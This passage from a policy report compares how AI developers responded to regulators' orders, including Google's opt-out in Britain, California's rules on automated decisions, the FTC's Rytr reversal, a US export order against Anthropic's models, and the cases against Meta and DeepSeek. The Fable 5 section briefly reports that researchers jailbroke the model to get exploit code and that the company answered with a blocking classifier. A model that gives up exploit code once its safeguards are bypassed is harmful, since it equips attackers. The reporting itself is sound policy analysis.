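Google then announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* a switch that lets site owners keep their sites out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Sites that opt out get no visitors from those features. Google started with some site owners in the UK and planned a worldwide release after testing. By about 9 July, site owners outside Britain were seeing the switch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). Google had told the CMA that it expected to launch parts of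 the control in June, about six months before most of the requirements were due to take effect on 3 December, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026).

The timing and place suggest that the regulator caused the change. Google first mentioned an opt-out on the day the consultation opened, and released it in Britain before anywhere else. The worldwide release may have had other causes. The European Commission is also investigating Google's use of online content for AI, and one system is simpler to run than two. The CMA's rule required much less than a worldwide release, since it covers only content that appears in AI answers shown to users in the UK.

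Google made this offer about 16 months after Bokkerink's removal, without waiting for ministers to intervene, although it had good reason to think the government wanted lighter regulation. No minister appears to have attacked the rule, and Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, presented it as a world first. The CMA also said it could bring forward further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers, so the question of payment remains open. A later CMA rule requires fair ranking in search results, including AI Overviews.

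Both British cases concern services that were already available. A later section examines launch records to see whether new models reached Britain late.

### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) enforces the state's own privacy law. The governor appoints two of the five members of the board that runs it, including the chair. The board spent more than a year drafting rules on automated decision-making technology, which is software that uses personal data to make decisions about people or help others make them.

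*Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists three activities that the draft covered: making significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job; extensive profiling; and training technology for these purposes on personal data. The training provision worried AI developers most, because it could cover a company that built a model and left all the decisions to its customers.

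The governor's opposition became public late in the process:

1. On 19 February 2025 Members of the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025) reached the agency, raising concerns about the AI rules in particular.
2. The board then told its staff to revise the proposals. According to MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025), members wanted to narrow some of the more aggressive ones.
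3. On 16 April the privacy group EPIC (2025) said the board had already weakened the draft and removed some of the rights it would have given Californians.
4. On 23 April Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board, warning of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs".
5. In May the agency published a narrower draft and invited comments until 2 June.
6. On 24 July the board adopted the rules by five votes to none.

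The board had begun to retreat before Newsom's letter, so the letter cannot have caused that first step. But the governor wrote that his office had been telling agency staff the same thing for a year. KQED, which obtained the letter, quotes the passage in *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The passage is rare direct evidence of the quiet influence that Weingast and Moran described. The public disagreement came after a year of private pressure, so a study that dated the governor's opposition to 23 April would get the order of events wrong.

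The May draft applied only to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, according to Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025). An employer that uses a chatbot to summarise job applications would probably fall outside the rules if a manager reads the summaries and makes her own decision, but it falls within them if it rejects everyone the software scores below 60. The final text also dropped the requirement that companies offer people an opt-out when training such systems, although companies that train them for significant decisions must still assess the risks.

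The two sides disagreed about who had won. EPIC blamed the weaker text on pressure from the technology industry, legislators and Newsom. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2025), complained that the requests from Newsom and some two dozen legislators had "fallen on deaf ears". EPIC was comparing the rules with the first draft, while CalChamber still faced rules it had hoped to avoid. The text better supports EPIC's account where AI developers are concerned, because the training provision was the part aimed at them.

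No developer is known to have changed a product because of the draft, and none had to. The National Law Review (2025) reported that businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The companies lobbied, and the governor's side largely prevailed before any duty applied. Unlike OpenAI in Italy, they lost no users in the meantime. This outcome gives developers a reason to seek political help while rules are still in draft.

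### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr is a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, which included a tool for drafting testimonials and product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against the company as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* reports that FTC staff described three of the five as familiar kinds of fraud. The Rytr case was more unusual because it concerned what customers could do with the tool. The FTC argued that the tool could add details the customer had never supplied, and so produce false reviews that misled shoppers. The two Republican commissioners voted against bringing the case.

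Rytr settled with the FTC by consenting to a final order that barred it from providing AI services for writing reviews or testimonials. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the FTC's legal theory.

President Donald Trump took office the following month and, on 23 January 2025, signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, modify or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

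The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* opens by citing both White House documents. The commissioners also found that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act, and that a company does not break the law merely because customters might misuse its service. These legal findings would have supported the same result without the plan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported both grounds.

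Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). One was the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had opposed the case as a commissioner in 2024. The White House plan therefore gave him an occasion to reverse a decision he already thought wrong. He might have reversed it without the plan, though perhaps not as soon.

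The Rytr case fits the definition of a clash only loosely. The White House acted to have such orders reversed, but it did not attack the Rytr order by name, and the commissioners who had issued it were no longer in charge to defend it. The disagreement was between successive administrations. In Italy, by contrast, the Garante stood by its order against ChatGPT while Salvini was criticising it.

Rytr accepted the ban in 2024, under the administration that had imposed it, without waiting for the government to win. The ban lasted about a year, and it is unclear whether Rytr then brought the review tool back. The reversal matters more to companies that might face similar orders than to Rytr, because a developer accused of supplying a tool for misuse now has a better reason to fight than to settle. A future commission could return to the earlier theory, because the reversal does not bind it, just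 as the 2024 order did not bind Ferguson.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The FTC cancelled the Rytr order to ease the burden on AI developers. Six months later, another part of the same administration imposed the heaviest restriction yet on an American AI product.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system in which the government could examine advanced models before release.

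Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

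Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order. The company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, but its older models stayed available. OpenAI had been able to obey the Italian order by blocking one country, because an internet connection usually shows a user's location, though not their nationality.

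#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, describes that risk as Lutnick's stated reason.

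Lawyers questioned whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows a foreign colleague controlled source code, the company has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends Fable a question receives only an answer and never sees the model's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power.

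The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Access to a model could therefore give away some of its technology, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The Harvard essay counters that showing someone a program's machine-readable code is not a deemed export under the rules, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. The order's breadth was even harder to defend, because it turned a rule about military intelligence in particular countries into a restriction on every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the security concern a factual basis.

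#### Who objected

Anthropic complied with a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since no one knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

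Newsday reported that more than 100 security specialists, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They argued that the models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that removing them hurt defenders. Politicians were more divided. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026), Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, defended treating such abilities as a security matter but warned against harming American companies. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the administration's approach ad hoc. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had tried to label it a supply chain risk after the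 company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses.

On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The questions included whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026).

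#### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick on 26 June exempted a list of approved American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his explanation that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

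By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5. This smaller AI system checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

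Anthropic's tests suggest that the new classifier did little for security. Several weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If the classifier did add little, its main effect was to satisfy the government's demand. The administration held that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously enough, a complaint about the company's conduct as much as the model's abilities. According to Anthropic, government testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong.

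The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Part of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing. The extra access before release is the larger concession, because it lets officials object while a launch can still be delayed.

The objections may have helped bring about the partial exemption, which came on the House members' deadline and three days after Legion sued. But it also followed two weeks of work on the safeguards, and in his letters Lutnick credited that work and Anthropic's commitments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. X's 2024 settlement with the Irish regulator had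 left a similar question open.

The executive itself imposed the suspension and no independent authority opposed it, so this was not a clash between a regulator and the government. It does show how a developer behaves when legislators, experts and customers, rather than a minister, oppose a restriction. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and had many prominent allies and a plausible legal case, but it changed the product instead of waiting for them to win. It lost customers each day the product was offline, much as OpenAI had during the Italian block.

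The order also affected companies that had not received one. At the government's request, another developer released its new models on 26 June first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to Mayer Brown. OpenAI had undergone government reviews that it called unsustainable, according to Axios. In a letter of 4 August published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), five Democratic senators criticised this case-by-case regulation and asked for a consistent policy.

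Lutnick gave his account of how the dispute had ended on 2 September. Asked whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he replied that the company had "done what we asked", Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

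## Comparison cases where the government did not object

Matteo Salvini attacked the Garante's order on ChatGPT, and within a month OpenAI had changed its service. If developers respond the same way to orders that no minister attacked, Salvini's attack probably made little difference to OpenAI's response.

Privacy and competition authorities in Brazil, Italy and South Korea took five measures between 2024 and 2026 that can serve as comparison cases. The measures concern only two developers, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

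### Whether ministers really stayed silent

No minister in the three countries appears to have attacked any of the five measures. These cases rest partly on an absence of evidence, because newspapers report what ministers say but not their silence. An attack as prominent as Salvini's would be hard to miss, but a remark in a parliamentary committee could still turn up and disqualify a case.

The evidence is best for South Korea, where several ministries, including defence and trade, had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers before the regulator acted, so the government distrusted the product too. In Brazil, the government announced the 2024 order against Meta in its own statement, according to The Star's *Brazil requires Meta to stop taking user data to train AI* (2024). But the data protection authority that issued the order, the ANPD, operated under the Justice Ministry, according to Digital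 Watch's *Brazil halts Meta's new privacy policy for AI training*. An authority that close to a ministry may discuss a contentious order with it first, so the ministry could have raised no objection because it had already agreed.

The evidence is weakest for Italy. Salvini was still deputy prime minister when the Garante acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, and he does not seem to have complained. But few Italian companies relied on DeepSeek, which had only just become popular, so he had less reason to object.

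A sixth case, the European Commission's order on WhatsApp, does not count as a comparison case because the Commission is itself the EU's executive. It is included below because it belongs to the same dispute as two of the other cases. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) raised the possibility of tension with the Trump administration, but a foreign government's objection would not make this a clash between a regulator and its own government.

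### Brazil's order on Meta's training data

Meta's new privacy policy for Brazil, updated on 26 June 2024, allowed the company to train generative AI on personal data from its platforms. Twelve days earlier, Meta had paused a similar plan in Europe at the Irish regulator's request. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy and stop the training. The ban covered all Meta products and included the data of people who did not use them, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024). Meta had to submit a policy without the training section, along with a signed declaration that it had stopped, or be fined 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day of non-compliance.

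Meta called the order "a setback for innovation and competitiveness in AI development", as Prensa Latina's *Brazil bans Meta from using user data for AI systems* reported, and asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD refused but gave Meta five more working days to prove it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. On 17 July, about when that extension ran out, Meta suspended its generative AI features in Brazil.

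The order required Meta to stop training on Brazilians' data, not to withdraw the features. Meta may have been cautious, since the features also handled personal data and the ANPD had just suspended part of the policy covering that data. Or it may have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were losing. Hirschman's argument about exit implies that developers will withdraw mainly from small markets whose governments want the product back. This withdrawal does not fit that pattern, because Brazil is one of Meta's largest markets and no minister had asked for the features back.

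The fine was too small to explain why Meta complied. A year of defiance would have cost Meta about $3.2 million, and its 2024 revenue was more than $160 billion. Meta probably had more to fear from Brazilian courts, which had temporarily blocked WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, 59 days after the order, when it accepted Meta's compliance plan. Meta agreed to tell users by email and in its apps how it would use their data, and to make it simpler for both users and non-users to object. The ban on using minors' data stayed in place until the authority made its final decision. In October Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, according to Gomes's (2026) *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* for the Brazilian competition authority, CADE. The assistant was soon the subject of another dispute.

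### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The Garante announced the request in *IA* (2025). In a reply dated the next day, DeepSeek said it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

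On 30 January the Garante rejected that reply and barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that DeepSeek clearly did. Its website still worked for people who had already registered. The Garante also found that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, had published its privacy policy only in English, and had not explained its legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek had no EU office, so the Garante could act alone, as it had against OpenAI.

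DeepSeek had withdrawn its app before the order, in response to a list of questions. It does not appear to have offered the Garante anything since. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is true of the app stores but not necessarily of the website, which the Garante had found still running on the day of the order.

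South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) began examining DeepSeek at about the same time, but DeepSeek responded very differently. It appointed a representative and accepted the PIPC's recommendation to suspend new downloads. AP (2025) reported that the apps disappeared from Korean app stores on the evening of Saturday 15 February. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

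On 24 April the PIPC published its findings. It told DeepSeek to secure a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The app returned four days later, after a 72-day suspension. The Sun reported that the new policy let users refuse the transfer of their data to several companies in China and the United States.

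Press accounts disagree about how voluntary DeepSeek's suspension and changes in South Korea were. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) called the suspension "self-imposed", while Korea JoongAng Daily's headline said that the regulator had "ordered" the changes. The PIPC had recommended both, and it left DeepSeek to decide when to return. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company accepted the recommendations only in part. The Korean case therefore resembles Meta's pause in Ireland more than the Garante's order.

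Neither the Italian nor the South Korean government objected, so government disagreement cannot explain why DeepSeek behaved so differently in the two countries within three months. The consequences of giving way are a better explanation. If DeepSeek had accepted that the GDPR applied in Italy, it would have accepted that it applied throughout the EU, where every national authority could have acted against it. Its concessions to the PIPC bound it only in South Korea. The PIPC's chairperson, Ko Hak-su, also said in March that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important, according to Asia Business Daily.

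The regulators' methods also differed. The Garante issued its order two days after first questioning DeepSeek, while the PIPC negotiated with the company for about ten weeks. But the Garante's order did not provoke DeepSeek's refusal, because the company had already denied that EU law applied to it.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Companies can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. An airline can use it to answer passengers' questions, and AI companies used it to let people chat with their assistants. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that, starting 15 January 2026, would bar AI companies from using the API if an AI assistant was the main thing they offered. The airline could keep its chatbot, but ChatGPT and smaller assistants such as Luzia would have to leave WhatsApp, while Meta AI would stay.

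Meta gave CADE a commercial reason as well as a technical one. Companies pay to send advertisements and order updates through WhatsApp, but replies to a customer's message are free, because Meta expects those companies to send paid messages too. A general chatbot mostly sends replies, so Meta was handling heavy traffic without being paid. Meta also argued that the chatbots were available through their own apps.

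During an investigation, competition authorities can impose temporary orders, called interim measures, when a breach seems plausible and waiting would cause harm that is difficult to undo. Three authorities concluded that Meta's terms met this standard.

#### Italy

In July 2025, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. According to its *Meta AI* (2025), it added the new WhatsApp terms to the case in November, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

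Meta nevertheless changed its terms for Italy. A clause quoted in Gomes's opinion lets chatbots serve WhatsApp users "who have registered phone numbers with an Italian country code", so someone in Munich with an Italian number could keep using a rival chatbot, while someone in Rome with a German number could not. The order almost certainly caused the exemption, which closely followed the authority's jurisdiction. By 10 February, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Meta had also introduced a charge for chatbots serving those users.

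#### Brazil

The companies behind the assistants Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE in November 2025. On 12 January 2026, CADE's investigative branch suspended Meta's new terms, with a fine of 250,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. It also barred Meta from introducing other terms with wholly or partly similar effects.

Meta told CADE on 16 January that it was changing the terms to allow the chatbots. It also appealed to CADE's tribunal and went to a federal court, which suspended the order. On 3 March the judge reversed that suspension, and the next day the tribunal unanimously upheld the order, as CADE announced.

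From 11 March, Meta then charged chatbot developers $0.0625 a message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*. At that rate, a developer would pay $37.50 a month to send one user 20 answers a day, when a full subscription to a leading chatbot cost about $20.

Meta argued that the order did not forbid charging for access. On 23 April CADE rejected this, ruled that Meta had to restore the original free access, and kept the daily fine in place until it did. The tribunal treated the price as a "constructive" refusal to deal, in which a company does not formally turn rivals away but offers terms so costly that few can accept them.

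The fine gave Meta little reason to back down. At five reais to the dollar, it comes to $50,000 a day, which Meta would earn back from 800,000 paid messages in a country with more than 150 million WhatsApp users. Meta would also gain if the message charge drove rivals off WhatsApp. The law firm Baptista's *Analysis of the WhatsApp case before CADE* (2026) still described the fine as unresolved in July.

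#### The European Commission

The Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and at first left Italy out because the AGCM had already acted. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections and announced that it intended to impose interim measures (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta reopened WhatsApp to rival assistants on 4 March, for a fee. Competition commissioner Ribera dated the objections to 6 March, after Meta's concession, in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), but the February press release shows that this date is wrong.

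On 15 April the Commission objected to the fee as well and extended the case to Italy, according to PPC Land (2026). Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported that Meta offered rivals a free month in May, but this did not satisfy the Commission either. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), published on 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that existed before October 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, June 2029.

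Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*) and complained that some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid service for free. It appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, and defying it would be far more expensive than in Brazil. The Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day, or about $27 million a day for a company that takes in $200 billion a year.

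### The cases side by side

The last two rows are not comparison cases, because the Commission's order cannot meet the definition and the ChatGPT order is the clash that the others are compared with.

| Authority and developer | Demand | Government's position | Developer's response | Days until response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANPD (Brazil) and Meta, 2024 | Stop training on personal data | No known objection; announced the order itself | Withdrew AI features, then agreed a compliance plan | 15 to the withdrawal, 59 to the end of the suspension |
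| Garante (Italy) and DeepSeek, 2025 | Answer questions, then stop processing Italians' data | No known objection | Removed its app and denied that the GDPR applied | 1 after the questions; no known change after the order |
| PIPC (South Korea) and DeepSeek, 2025 | Suspend downloads, then fix privacy faults | No known objection; ministries had blocked DeepSeek themselves | Suspended downloads, changed its policy and returned | 72 from suspension to return, 4 after the findings |
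| AGCM (Italy) and Meta, 2025 | Suspend the WhatsApp terms | No known objection | Exempted Italian numbers, then charged rivals | 48 at most |
| CADE (Brazil) and Meta, 2026 | Suspend the WhatsApp terms | No known objection | Said it would comply, went to court, then charged rivals | 4 |
| European Commission and Meta, 2026 | Restore free access to WhatsApp | The Commission is the executive | Offered paid access, then appealed | 23 after the objections; about two months from the order to the appeal |
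| Garante and OpenAI, 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data | Deputy prime minister objected | Blocked Italy, changed its service and returned | 1 to the block, 29 to the return |

### Compared with the ChatGPT order

OpenAI's case is the only clash so far that fits in such a table, because California's governor opposed draft rules that did not yet require anything of developers, and the FTC's order against Rytr was already in force when a new administration opposed the order.

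OpenAI blocked Italian users before Salvini spoke, so how long the dispute took to settle is a more useful measure than how quickly the company imposed the block. Italians got ChatGPT back 29 days after the order. Meta's suspension in Brazil lasted 59 days and DeepSeek's in South Korea lasted 72, an average of about 66. If the Italian government's objection accounts for the whole difference, it shortened the dispute by about five weeks.

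But the developers did not face the same pressure to settle, because a developer that loses its whole service in a country has more reason to hurry, whatever ministers think of the order. OpenAI lost every user in Italy who could not get round the block. DeepSeek's website stayed open to Koreans, and anyone could still download its models and run them without sending data to the company. Meta kept Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp running in Brazil throughout.

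The result also depends on the starting point. If the count begins when the regulator published its conditions, OpenAI needed 17 days and DeepSeek only four, so the government's objection would seem to have slowed OpenAI down. Neither starting point is clearly better. DeepSeek had been negotiating for weeks and probably knew what the PIPC would demand, while OpenAI received its list on 11 April and still had to build the forms.

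Delays also vary widely when regulators and governments do not clash. Meta's training plan was on hold for 59 days in Brazil and 347 days in the EU, although the developer and the plan were essentially the same and neither government is on record as objecting. The Irish regulator took longer mainly because it waited for a European opinion. This variation makes it difficult to draw conclusions from the five weeks above.

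In Brazil and South Korea, as in Italy in 2023, the developer explained its use of data more clearly and gave people more control over it. None of the settlements required a developer to retrain a model. Salvini's support did not get OpenAI more lenient terms, at least in the kind of change it made. This supports the view that his disagreement with the regulator had little effect, though similar privacy laws would also lead regulators to make similar demands.

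Meta also went to court in Brazil and the EU without any known ally in the executive. It had less to lose by fighting the WhatsApp orders than OpenAI would have had by fighting the ChatGPT order, because Meta kept its own users while it litigated. OpenAI had a sympathetic deputy prime minister, but its product was blocked, and it negotiated.

### How much five cases can support

Only two of the five comparison cases, the suspensions in Brazil and South Korea, ended in a settlement after a measurable time. If government disagreement had no effect and these two cases were otherwise like the ChatGPT dispute, the ChatGPT dispute would still have a one-in-three chance of being the shortest of the three. For that chance to fall to 5%, the usual standard in statistics, it would have to be shorter than 19 comparable cases without a clash.

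Adding the WhatsApp cases would not strengthen the comparison much, because they are not independent of one another. They involve the same company and the same terms, and CADE cited both the Italian order and the Commission's investigation when it upheld its own order. Meta may also have treated them as one negotiation, since it introduced its fee in Italy, Brazil and the rest of the EU within a few weeks.

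Ministers tend to defend popular products, which also helps explain why they objected to the ChatGPT order but not in these cases. The WhatsApp orders gave people access to more chatbots, so even a minister eager to promote AI had no reason to attack them. DeepSeek was new and Chinese, and few people depended on it.

Developers changed their privacy practices, withdrew products and sued regulators even where the regulator and its government had no public quarrel, so a clash is not necessary for any of these responses. Showing that a clash made a particular response faster or more likely would require a closer comparison. The best would have been a 2023 order blocking ChatGPT in a country whose ministers did not object, but no other European authority issued one.

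## Launch records showing how often models reached Europe late

Orders against generative AI are too rare to support firm comparisons, but launches are common and their dates are public. A developer that expects trouble from a regulator can release a model late in Europe or not at all, even if no authority has told it to. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counted such cases in a study published in June 2026.

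### 375 releases by four developers

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records which models reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or never, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason. The models it lists under "regulation" are therefore those that developers probably held back because of the law, whether or not a regulator had acted.

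| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| Meta's releases late or missing | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, web version only | None |
| Public models late or missing, January to May 2026 | None | None |

GovAI attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The total of 68 is roughly the sum of the EU and UK cases, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. GovAI's summary doesn't divide the 56 between the two markets, but simple arithmetic shows that regulation was the main cause of delay for 8% to 11% of all releases in the EU and 4% to 7% in the UK.

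GovAI calls these attributions tentative. Much of the public evidence about causes comes from the developers, and a developer short of chips would rather blame a regulator. Another that is negotiating quietly with the Irish DPC may prefer to give no reason, which would hide some regulatory delays. But regulation would still account for more than half of the 68 cases even if GovAI had wrongly blamed it for 21 of them.

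Assigning each delay one main cause also simplifies mixed cases. Google had already held Bard back from the EU for 12 weeks when the DPC objected. A researcher could reasonably class the whole delay as regulatory, because caution about European law probably explains much of that earlier wait.

Privacy law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers trained on personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act or other laws had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement might create new barriers.

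### One developer and one model

Meta raises the averages considerably. If it made a quarter of the 375 releases, the other three developers would have released about 6% of their models late or not at all in the EU, and about 4% in the UK. A policymaker worried about Europe's access to AI in general should give those figures more weight than the 11%.

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, had the 71-day wait. During that time it was the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. EU users could not use it through Anthropic's website until mid-May, but European programmers could build it into their own products from the first day. The delay applied to the whole chatbot service, because Anthropic had not yet opened its website to EU users for any model. British users already had the service and did not have to wait.

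GovAI found that delays generally became less common over time. It suggests this is because developers have built proper compliance departments and have more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how privacy law applies. The decline came before any change to the GDPR, since the Commission's Digital Omnibus is still a bill. No public model was late in the first five months of 2026.

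That figure leaves out models developers offered only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. If the strongest models increasingly go to chosen customers, Europeans may have less access to them even if no public release is late. The month after the data end, an American export-control order cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's two newest models, and GovAI suggests US security policy may now be the bigger obstacle for Europe.

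Markeviciute wrote in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that EU rules were "stalling AI adoption", but the GovAI study measured when models became available, not how many people or companies used them. In the same article, GovAI researcher John Lidiard concluded more narrowly that policymakers should count delayed access as one factor when they design rules for AI.

### Similar law, different regulators

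Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so developers have nearly the same duties towards British and EU users. In Britain, a single regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces them. Models were still delayed more often in the EU, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower clarification of how the law applies to language models.

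A government that accepted both complaints would need a different remedy for each. It could address slow clarification with more staff and earlier guidance, without asking regulators to be more lenient. Aggressive enforcement is harder to change without affecting the regulators' independence.

The gap of about 15 releases also has other possible causes. American companies launch first in English, which British users speak. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest platforms, has applied since 2023, while Britain had no comparable law in force until the start of 2025. The 15 releases may also reflect fewer than 15 decisions, because one refusal by Meta to license a family of models in the EU can add several entries to the list.

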